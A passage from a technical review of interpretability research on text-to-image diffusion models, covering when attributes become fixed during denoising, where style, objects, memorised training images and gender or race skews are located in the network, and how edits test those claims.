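An object placed at random would land in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the layout edit worked well only in the early stage. In the middle stage it mostly distorted the picture, and in one case it turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book that filled the scene. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, so they scored highest on LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look. Style edits in the middle stage changed the style and left the objects in place, while late ones changed only minor textures.

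The 78% for late style edits is weak evidence against that last point because the measure is lenient. Tinaz and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the target style by any amount, so an edit with only random effects might score around 50%. The average increase in similarity is more informative. It was 0.021 in the middle stage, compared with 0.007 early and 0.006 late.

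The layout comparison also has a problem, because each stage used different features and edits of different strength. On the researchers' own scale, the middle edits were a tenth as strong as the early ones, and the late edits were a quarter as strong. The weaker edits could explain part of the drop from 80% to 35%.

### Switching the prompt partway through

To measure timing, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues used the mid-run change of prompt described earlier, which they call Prompt-Conditioned Intervention. A run starts with a base prompt $P_b$, switches at time $t$ to a concept prompt $P_c$, and keeps the new prompt until the end. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-3B, then answers a yes-or-no question about the finished picture. The concept insertion success at time $t$ is the share of "yes" answers over $N$ seeds:

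$$C(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V\!\left(x_0^{(i)}\bigl(P_b \xrightarrow{\;t\;} P_c\bigr)\right),$$

where $x_0^{(i)}$ is the finished picture from seed $i$ and $V$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They used 100 seeds, after resampling from 1,000 showed that more would add little stability.

To summarise a curve, they record its crossing times for success rates of 50% and 70%:

$$t_q = \min\{\,t : C(t) \ge q\,\}.$$

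Because $t$ falls during the run, $t_{50}$ is the latest time at which switching still works at least half the time. A high crossing time means the concept must be introduced early. The gap $t_{70} - t_{50}$ shows how abruptly the success rate falls as the switch is made later.

Before measuring, they discard seeds whose base-prompt picture already shows the concept. If too few seeds remain, they also steer the first part of the run away from the concept. This makes it easier to attribute a "yes" to the switch, but the sample is unusual when the concept is common. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often adds mountains to "a realistic photo of a landscape", so a curve for mountains describes the minority of landscapes that would otherwise have had none.

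They tested about 800 concept descriptions, placing each concept in eight contexts, on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour locked earliest and most abruptly. Age and gender locked around the middle of the run. Ethnicity tended to stay open longer than the other demographic attributes in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories, such as glasses, were usually the last human attribute to lock:

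| Model | Latest switch for 50% success | Latest switch for 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In SDXL, a request for an accessory still works half the time when it is made 59% of the way through the run. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits have a 50% crossing time of 0.69, so a request for one must come within the first 31% of the run to work at least half the time. Rewording the base prompt changed the success rates slightly but not the overall pattern.

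Concepts generally locked earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in the other three models. These two are rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to image along nearly straight paths. Some of the difference may come from the noise schedules, because Sammani and colleagues compare the models by position on the time scale, and two models can have different amounts of noise left at the same position.

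Averages over a category also hide large effects of context. In SDXL, a prompt switch could add a baby to a playground later in denoising than to a bus stop, medical scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to one in a street, and a cat to a living room later than a horse. Likewise, a female football player or a male cashier required an earlier switch than a male football player or a female cashier. An auditor who tests only typical pairings would overestimate how late an attribute can still be changed in unusual ones.

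Requesting two concepts together mostly left their curves unchanged. One exception in Stable Diffusion 2.1 was "female" with "sketch", which could both still be inserted later in denoising when requested together than when requested alone.

An early switch succeeds more often but changes more of the rest of the picture. Sammani and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the edited picture remained to the original, over 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. Similarity was 0.93 for switches at the 30% crossing time, 0.89 at the 50% crossing time and 0.77 at the 90% crossing time. To compare the same face with and without glasses, an auditor should switch as late as possible while still succeeding often enough.

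They also ran the switch in reverse, from the concept prompt to the base prompt, to measure concept deletion success. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, deletion tended to stop working considerably earlier in the run than insertion did, so a crossing time for insertion is a poor guide to when an attribute can still be removed. They suggest that starting with the concept prompt commits the run to the concept from the first steps. The new prompt is also a weak instruction, because "a person" removes the request for an old person without specifying a young one. Because of such complications, they found deletion less stable and harder to interpret, and they use insertion as their main measure.

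### Two answers about style

The two studies seem to contradict each other on style. Tinaz and colleagues could steer it only in the middle of denoising, while Sammani and colleagues found that it is among the first attributes to become fixed.

Much of the conflict arises because the interventions last for different lengths of time. A prompt switched at $t = 0.9$ stays in effect through the middle stage and until the end, whereas an early activation edit in Tinaz and colleagues' experiment stops at $t = 0.6$. An early prompt switch may therefore succeed because the new prompt acts during the middle stage, when activation edits also work.

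Results for switches made midway through denoising are harder to reconcile. When Sammani and colleagues switched SDXL to a new style halfway through generating a bowl of fruit, insertion success was about zero. For a kitchen interior, changing the style remained possible for longer. Yet Tinaz and colleagues report 93% success for edits made between 0.6 and 0.2.

Three differences could account for this. Tinaz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is older than any of the five models in the other study. They injected a style vector directly into the bottleneck at a strength they chose, whereas a new prompt acts through the cross-attention layers at a strength set by the guidance scale. They also counted any rise in similarity as a success, so a sandier texture or some smoother lines could be enough, while the other study required a yes from Qwen-VL to a question about the style of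 the whole picture.

The activation edits show that changes made in the middle steps can still affect how a picture looks, but switching the prompt at that point was often too late to change the style a viewer would describe. A fairer comparison would use one model and one evaluator, and switch to the style prompt for the middle stage only.

### When the text stops mattering

Prompt switching shows that attributes requested late in denoising don't appear, but not what happens inside the network to cause this. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) investigates the cause in FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer that generates an image in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks keep the activations for the prompt's words and the image's patches in separate streams, which exchange information through attention.

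They trained small networks called transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Transcoders can be used to trace how a feature in an early layer contributes to one in a later layer. The resulting attribution graph shows which earlier features raised or lowered a chosen feature, and by how much.

In graphs built for 20 picture features at each of the four steps, text supplied 89.9% of the attribution on average at the first step. By the last step, it supplied 5.4%, and the picture's own activations supplied the rest. Text's share fell for all 20 features. Some shift was inevitable because the picture stream contains only noise at the start, but the near-disappearance of text's contribution by the end is informative.

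To test this causally, they suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 cat prompts with three seeds each. Annotators then compared each altered picture with the original without knowing which condition had produced it. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat in 26 of 36 generations (72.2%), while suppression during the last two steps removed it in none of the 36. Even if the 36 pictures are treated as independent, the true removal rate for late suppression could be as high as about 8%, but the difference between early and late suppression is far too large to be due to chance.

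The late result applies only to suppressing the word. By the third step the picture stream already contains the cat, so suppressing the word no longer has much effect. Suppressing the cat features in the picture stream at that point might still remove the cat.

Mazur and colleagues also show one example of style. For "A cat, watercolor painting", suppressing the watercolour features in the first two of four steps removed the style, while suppressing them in the last two left the picture looking the same. This fits the prompt-switching results better than it fits a strict rule that style is decided in the middle stage. But the first two steps are half the run, so they overlap with the middle stage as Tinaz and colleagues define it.

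The shift from text to picture is more complete in some models than in others. Mazur and colleagues repeated the attribution analysis on two more models, matching the steps by noise level. By the last step, the picture's share of the attribution had risen from 22.1% to 93.9% in FLUX.1-dev, but only from 8.5% to 63.9% in Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium. Text therefore still contributes over a third of the attribution at that step in Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, although Sammani and colleagues found that concepts lock early in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both findings can hold because a prompt can still support what is already in the picture after it can no longer replace it.

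### Why the window is narrow

Denoising is gradual, yet an attribute can become fixed within a few steps. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a mixture of two Gaussian clusters. The numbers below are invented, but the formulas follow from that model.

Suppose that half the training pictures are horses and half are cars. Describe each picture by a single number: horses lie around +20 and cars around −20, both with a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise with the formula $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\epsilon$ moves the two centres to $\pm 20a_t$. The standard deviation stays at 1, because $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$. A noisy state $y$ then leads to a horse with probability

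$$p(\text{horse}\mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\,(20a_t)\,y}}.$$

When $a_t$ is tiny, the exponent is close to zero and the probability is close to one half, whatever the state is. As $a_t$ grows, even a small difference in $y$ makes one outcome nearly certain.

To measure when an attribute is decided, Biroli and colleagues stop a run, copy its state, and let the two copies continue with independent noise. The copies end in the same cluster half the time if the outcome is still open, and always if it is settled.

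| Weight of the picture, $a_t$ | Centres of the two clusters | Both copies end in the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | ±0.1 | 50% |
| 0.025 | ±0.5 | 60% |
| 0.05 | ±1 | 78% |
| 0.10 | ±2 | 97% |
| 0.15 | ±3 | 99.8% |

Most of the change happens while $a_t$ rises from 0.025 to 0.10, when the weight of the noise, $b_t$, is still above 0.99. As $a_t$ rises from 0.10 to 1, the model adds detail to a horse or a car and hardly ever turns one into the other.

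Biroli and colleagues call this transition speciation. In general, they place it at the point where $a_t^2\Lambda = 1$, where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the training data along its main direction. In the example, $\Lambda = 20^2 + 1 = 401$, which gives $a_t \approx 0.05$, the middle row of the table. They also describe a later transition, in which a model that had learned its training set perfectly would collapse onto a single training picture.

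*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases, under the same criteria, in models that corrupt discrete symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a speciation time for models that generate several kinds of data together.

If the clusters were twice as far apart, each agreement level in the table would occur at half the value of $a_t$. Large differences between pictures therefore become fixed before small ones. Whatever the distance between clusters, agreement rises from 60% to 97% as $a_t$ quadruples. The number of denoising steps this takes depends on the noise schedule.

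*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves that such decisions can form a hierarchy. One example has four clusters, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Adding a little noise to a point and then denoising it returns it to its own cluster. With more noise, the point may land in the neighbouring cluster, and with much more, in any of the four. Generation runs in the opposite order, settling first on a pair of neighbouring clusters and then on one of the two.

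Their first proof required each cluster to have a single, well-behaved peak. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed that requirement. Take brown cats as a subgroup of cats, and measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose that, at some noise level, noisy brown cats are within $\varepsilon$ of noisy cats in general, while noisy cats are still at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ away from everything else. Denoising the brown cats from that level then produces cats of all colours, and the result differs from the model's ordinary distribution of cats by at most

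$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $W$ is the frequency of everything else divided by the frequency of cats. The species is settled at that level and the colour is not. For two round Gaussian clusters, they show that the width of the window does not depend on the number of dimensions, which matters because a latent has thousands.

The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If cats make up 1% of pictures, $W$ is 99 and the bound is about $71\varepsilon$, which is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is very small. There may also be no noise level that meets both conditions, in which case the theorem predicts no window.

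### Fresh noise and new prompts give different times

Li and Chen tried the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They added noise to finished pictures, denoised them, and used CLIP to check which attributes survived. For 250 pictures of cars, agreement with the original on the background fell by 25% as the starting point for denoising moved from $t = 0.96$ to 0.98. Agreement on size fell by 15% between 0.94 and 0.98, and agreement on colour fell less sharply, between 0.90 and 0.94. The background and size therefore settle before the colour during generation.

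They also tested 200 portraits of laboratory technicians. When they denoised from $t = 0.80$, more than 80% of the new pictures had the same perceived gender as the original. From 0.84, only about half did, as expected by chance if men and women were equally common. Gender is therefore decided within the first fifth of the run, well before the midpoint that Sammani and colleagues reported.

The two experiments measure different things. Li and Chen use a gender-neutral prompt and measure when the run settles on one gender. Sammani and colleagues measure how late an explicit request can still change that outcome. A strong request should still work for some time after the run has settled.

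The horse-and-car example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the state is at the centre of the car cluster, $y = -20a_t$, when a new prompt arrives under which 99% of pictures are horses. The log-odds of a horse become

$$\ln 99 - 2\,(20a_t)^2.$$

Switching the prompt at $a_t = 0.05$ gives a 93% chance of a horse, compared with 12% without the switch. At $a_t = 0.076$, the switch still works half the time. If only 80% of pictures under the new prompt are horses, the 50% point moves earlier, to $a_t = 0.042$. A model may well follow an unusual request less reliably, so this could also explain why the prompt has to add a horse to a living room earlier than a cat. The calculation goes beyond what these papers prove, and it leaves out guidance, which would strengthen the prompt's effect.

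The theory also assumes that attributes come in separate groups. Li and Chen point out that colours do not, so an orange car should turn red or yellow with less added noise than it needs to turn purple. Age is also a continuum, so its crossing time depends partly on where the evaluator draws the line between "adult" and "old".

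## Which parts of the network carry an attribute?

Switching the prompt shows how late an attribute can still change, but not which parts of the network produce it. To find those parts, researchers intervene on one component at a time. A component may be a layer, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer), a neuron (one of a layer's output numbers) or a single weight. Studies of Stable Diffusion have located visual knowledge in parts ranging from most of the U-Net to a single neuron, largely because they test different things.

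### Causal tracing

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where language models keep facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. The method compares three runs of a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh":

1. In the clean run, the model works normally and the researchers record its activations.
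2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer was enough to bring it back. The layer's indirect effect is the restored picture's CLIP similarity to the original prompt minus the corrupted picture's. Suppose the clean picture scores 0.30 and the corrupted one 0.20. A layer that raises the score to 0.28 recovers 80% of the loss, and one that raises it to 0.21 recovers 10%.

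The layers that could restore an attribute were scattered across the U-Net, with more in the expanding half, and they differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer, where grid positions exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers generally restored little, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, could restore the attribute. Basu and colleagues then edited one matrix in that layer to change who appears as President of the United States. Similarity to the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit failed in the encoder's other eleven self-attention layers.

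The edit changed which picture the words lead to, but the U-Net still has to produce it, so this does not mean that the text encoder stores the president's face or Van Gogh's brushwork.

### What failed to carry over

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single location in its text encoder, but SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder, did not. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore an attribute, and the researchers found no strong candidates in DeepFloyd's U-Net.

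They therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a house in the style of painting", and gives all the others the original prompt. If Van Gogh's style disappears, those layers were necessary for it. The table gives the first layer of the group with the largest effect.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
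|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

In DeepFloyd, the depiction of the British monarch depended on layers starting at layer 6, and that of the US president on layers starting at layer 12. In OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, attributes had the same locations as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture matters more than training data. But fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited the locations.

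The 2023 study found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, while the 2024 study found that a few of them control style. Both results can be right, because restoring one cross-attention layer leaves all the others passing on a corrupted prompt, and one layer may not be able to outweigh them. Replacing the prompt in the few layers that normally deliver the style can still remove it. LocoGen also searches only groups of adjacent cross-attention layers, so it could not have found the self-attention layer that restored style in the 2023 study.

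### Scoring every weight

Causal tracing looks for components that help to produce an attribute. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2025), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, also look for components that suppress it, and they score individual weights instead of layers. Let $J(w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses a concept. A first-order approximation estimates the effect of setting weight $w_i$ to zero:

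$$J(w) - J(w \text{ with } w_i = 0) \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. A negative score means removing the weight should raise $J$. Scoring every weight takes one forward and one backward pass, rather than a separate experiment for each weight.

To find weights that promote a concept, they defined $J$ as the squared difference between the noise estimates for the concept prompt and an empty prompt. They then zeroed about 0.1% of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures for each of ten objects, and used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to identify the object in each picture. In a separate experiment on five of the objects, they removed weights with negative scores.

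| Object | Original model | Promoting weights removed | Suppressing weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 0.4% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 0.2% | 94.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 0.2% | 93.4% |

The result for cassette players is weak evidence of removal, because the original model produced only 36 recognisable ones in 500 attempts. Golf balls are a better test, and accuracy for them fell from 95.8% to 4.2%. Average accuracy over all ten objects fell from 78% to 2%.

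Removing the weights that Nguyen and colleagues identified lowered average accuracy on the other nine objects from 78% to 71%, so their conclusion that other concepts are unaffected is too strong. They also conclude that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights. Whether this is right depends on what "localised" means, because their procedure removes a small share of each row of weights in every linear layer of the U-Net. The U-Net has roughly 860 million weights, so 0.1% could amount to several hundred thousand, scattered through the network. This is compatible with the earlier finding that many layers contribute.

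The amplification results should be read with more caution. The search for suppressing weights used a different definition of $J$, based on the model's training loss on five real photographs of each object. These photographs were chosen from ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and the same classifier was used to evaluate the results. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the classifier's biases, although images generated from the same seeds did gain visible details of the object. Because the two searches define $J$ differently, the promoting and suppressing weights are not opposite ends of one scale.

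### Words, heads and transformer blocks

An auditor can also remove one word from the prompt and see which cross-attention heads respond. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) do this in Stable Diffusion with the seed fixed. For each head, they record how much each word contributes and compare the distributions before and after the removal. The difference gives the head's "spike score". They report that heads specialise and that the pattern changes over the denoising steps.

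A high spike score shows that removing the word changed what the head did, but not that the head caused the change in the picture. Testing that would require altering the head while keeping the prompt the same. Removing a word can also change the vectors of the words that remain. *Follow the Flow* (2026) gives the example "a pool by a table", in which the vector for "pool" comes to represent a pool table.

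Even a single attention head may be too coarse a unit. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues find concepts in low-dimensional subspaces of what cross-attention layers write into the latent.

For transformers, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, combine a cheap measurement with an intervention. They first measure how much word $j$ adds to image patch $i$ in each block:

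$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_h \mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Bigr\rVert.$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention from the patch to the word in head $h$, and $v^h_j W^h_o$ is what the word contributes through that head. They average the result over patches, prompts and seeds, and pick the blocks with the highest values. They then feed those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", and check whether Batman disappears from the image.

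Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-alpha. In PixArt-alpha, replacing the prompt in 4 of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12. In FLUX, knowledge of copyrighted characters, places and celebrities was more concentrated than knowledge of animals. A test of every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-alpha checked the low-compute method of choosing blocks by attention. The best run lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks chosen by attention.

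Attention can be misleading without such a check. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, which wraps the user's prompt in fixed formatting markers. With short prompts, 76% of the attention from image patches to text went to five of these markers, which carry little of the prompt's meaning at first. According to Li and colleagues, the first block moves the prompt's meaning into the image patches, the markers receive it from the patches in the second block, and later blocks read it from the markers.

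Heads that still attended to the prompt's own words mattered little in the late denoising steps. Removing a quarter of all heads in those steps, starting with those that attended most to the prompt, lowered accuracy on a test of prompt-following by 1.4 points. This is less surprising because DifFRACT had already found that suppressing text features late in FLUX's denoising has little effect. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) removed the most-attended token at each step in Stable Diffusion 3 over 553 prompts, and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before.

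All these experiments trace what the prompt asks for. Unstated attributes may depend on other layers. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) found that probes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally predict gender better from activations after self-attention layers than from those after cross-attention layers.

### Memorised pictures as a test case

"Van Gogh's style" has no exact boundary, so it is hard to say whether a model still contains it. A memorised training picture is easier to test, because the model either reproduces it or does not. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some training pictures almost exactly when given their original captions, whatever the seed.

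*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, NeMo, for finding the neurons that cause a model to copy training images. NeMo searches the cross-attention value layers, which determine what each word contributes to the image. It switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption, then switches them back on one at a time to find which must stay off to prevent the copying.

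For exact copies, the median was four neurons, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the identified neurons lowered similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale designed to detect copies. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80, which is strong evidence that the identified neurons matter.

It is much less plausible that these neurons contain the pictures. A neuron in these layers has 768 incoming weights, while even one picture's latent has 16,384 numbers. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly memorised captions, which makes them look more like shared switches than storage. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

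In *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers later tested whether removing the neurons removes the pictures. After pruning the model, they searched for new text vectors that would make it reproduce each picture, starting from the caption's vectors and adjusting them for 50 steps. They counted a picture as memorised if at least one of ten seeds produced a close copy.

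| Model and pictures | Copied with the original caption | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pictures, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised pictures, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Pictures that were not memorised | 0% | 0% |

Wanda, another pruning method, removes weights from different layers. The last row is needed because the text vectors contain 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, enough in principle to describe a picture to a model that has never seen it. The search raised the similarity of the non-memorised pictures from 0.17 to 0.48, so the vectors supplied some information, but not enough for a copy. Forcing the model to copy an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps.

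Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local. For one memorised picture, they searched for text vectors that trigger a copy, starting from 100 random points, and every search succeeded. The vectors were far apart, and the activations they caused differed about as much as those for captions of different memorised pictures. NeMo and Wanda also picked different weights depending on which vectors triggered the copy.

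These results show that many different triggers can produce the same image. The triggers could still all act through a small set of weights later in the computation, particularly as the main activation comparison covers only the first denoising step. Fine-tuning all the model's weights against such triggers lowered the copying rate to 2%, but this does not show that all the weights needed to change. An attempt with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, failed.

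Where memorisation is located is still disputed. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces it to a few heads, mostly in early layers, and reports that these heads contain 61% of the neurons NeMo identified. The significance of this overlap depends on how many heads were selected, since a random half of the heads would contain about half of the neurons. Both methods also start from the memorised captions, so they may have found the route from caption to picture rather than where the picture itself is stored.

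### Telling a store from a switch

Knocking out a component and rerunning the original prompt cannot show whether the component stores an attribute or only controls access to it. A component that controls access may be essential even if it contains almost no information about the attribute. The test can also miss components that do store the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that transformers can represent the same information in several places, and if two components each hold a full copy, removing either one alone changes nothing.

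A successful edit does not show where an attribute is located either. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues, who changed facts in language models by editing layers that causal tracing had not identified.

The most useful follow-up, used in *Finding Dori*, is to remove the component, search for other triggers, and run an equally long search for pictures the model never memorised. If the search recovers the memorised picture much more easily than the others, the remaining network still holds information about it. If the picture doesn't return, the auditor also needs to check that the model still makes other pictures well. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% stopped the copying but badly damaged the model, so the lack of copying is weak evidence about where the picture was stored.

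Transplanting weights would test storage more directly. An auditor could fine-tune a model until it memorises a new picture, then move only the suspected weights into a copy saved before the fine-tuning. If the picture's caption now produces the picture, those weights hold the information that the earlier model lacked. The auditor should also transplant a random set of the changed weights of the same size, because if that works too, the information is spread widely or held in several places.

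## What do interventions reveal about attributes the prompt never mentions?

Auditors usually test for attributes the prompt doesn't mention without access to the model's internals. They generate many pictures for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of an engineer", use a classifier to label each person's perceived gender, age or race, and compare each group's share with a reference. These counts can't show which part of the system produces a skew or which visual details account for it.

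The comparison also depends on a value judgement about which reference a model ought to match, which measurement can't settle. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys the references that auditors use. Demographic parity means equal shares of every group, while proportional representation requires the pictures to match outside statistics, such as employment figures. In one audit the paper cites, only 8 of 43 occupations were within 5% of the US workforce figures. In another, about 10% of a model's engineers were women, compared with 25% in its training data. A model that drew 25% would match its training data but still be far from parity.

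After choosing a reference, an auditor must also decide how large a deviation from it is acceptable. Smith and colleagues find that most studies report a distance from their reference but set no threshold.

### Finding and scaling bias features

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) look inside diffusion models for features that control gender, age and race. Their method, DiffLens, begins with a sparse autoencoder trained on the bottleneck of a U-Net. They apply DiffLens to Stable Diffusion and to P2, which generates faces without a prompt.

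To find the relevant features, they train a small classifier to predict an attribute, such as "male", from the bottleneck's activations. They then score each feature by how much it contributes to the prediction. If $s$ is the list of feature coefficients, $s'$ a baseline and $F(s)$ the predicted probability of "male", the score of feature $i$ is

$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(s' + \alpha(s-s')\bigr)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha.$$

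The integral averages the classifier's sensitivity to feature $i$ as all the coefficients move gradually from the baseline to their actual values. If a coefficient rises from 0 to 4 and the average sensitivity is 0.05, the feature accounts for 0.20 of the probability. Shi and colleagues add up these scores over 1,000 pictures and all denoising steps. For gender in P2, they keep the 30 highest-scoring features out of 4,096.

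So far this shows only which features the classifier, a probe, relies on. The model itself may not use the same features. To test this causally, they multiply the selected coefficients by a constant, or add a constant to them, during generation and pass on only the decoded difference. FairFace, a standard face classifier, then labels the finished pictures.

Shi and colleagues measure imbalance by fairness discrepancy, the straight-line distance between the shares of the groups and equal shares. For two groups, where one has share $p$, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,\lvert p - \tfrac12\rvert$. A 90 to 10 split scores 0.57 and a 53 to 47 split scores 0.04. They compared several ways of choosing what to edit in P2:

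| What they edited | Gender discrepancy | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| Neurons with the highest attribution scores | 0.072 | 0.86 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 0.303 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest attribution scores | 0.002 | 0.95 |

The fourth row is a partial control. Editing the most active features made the imbalance worse, so editing just any features does not balance the pictures. Scaling the selected features further changed P2's ratio of men to women from about 3:7 to 7:3.

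They then tested Stable Diffusion on faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 pictures per occupation. Zaleska and colleagues later ran their method, ICM, on the same model and compared the results with Shi and colleagues' published figures. ICM adds probe directions to the outputs of two to four self-attention layers. The last row of the table gives the largest possible discrepancy, which occurs when every picture shows the same group.

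| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| ICM (steering) | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Fine-tuning the model | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Latent Direction (learned bottleneck directions) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| H-Distribution (bottleneck guidance by a classifier) | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Every picture in one group | 0.707 | 0.816 | 0.866 |

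DiffLens has the lowest discrepancy for gender and age but does much worse on race, where three other methods beat it. Shi and colleagues suggest that racial categories are hard to define from appearance and that unbalanced training data may make the features unstable. Their settings are consistent with this explanation, since they multiplied the features for Black faces by 5 but those for Asian and Indian faces by only 1.5.

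These scores are weaker evidence about the origin of the skew than they seem. For Stable Diffusion, the program picks a group at random for each batch and scales up only that group's features, so much of the balance comes from the random draw. A low discrepancy shows that the features can push a picture towards the chosen group, but the model's original preference for male firefighters could come from elsewhere.

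The features also show what "gender" consists of in these pictures. Shi and colleagues inspected them by hand and found short hair, moustaches, a lowered head and a side pose. The side-pose feature was also linked to age, because it often appeared in pictures of older men. Adding short hair may change FairFace's label without changing much else about the face. In P2, FairFace also labelled the pictures used to train the classifier, so the search may favour details that FairFace is sensitive to.

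### Correcting the skew before denoising

An auditor can also change the gender balance by editing the text encoder rather than the denoising network, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations for about 257,000 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. For each profession, they subtracted the women's average features from the men's to get a gender direction. During generation, they shift the encoding of the job word slightly against this direction. For a profession outside the list, they use a weighted mixture of the 28 directions.

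Their skew measure is the share of pictures showing the more common gender, averaged over 83 professions with ten pictures each. In SDXL, the edit lowered it by over 6%. A model equally likely to show either gender would still score about 62%, because ten pictures seldom split five and five. The measure therefore exaggerates the imbalance in models that are close to balanced.

The denoising network is unchanged, so part of the skew must be correctable before the first denoising step. The edit's success does not show that the skew originates in the text encoder, because edits to the bottleneck and to a few self-attention layers also shift gender.

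These methods mostly target U-Nets and CLIP text encoders. *FairFlow* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer approach to stereotypes in diffusion transformers.

### Rare attributes that nobody named

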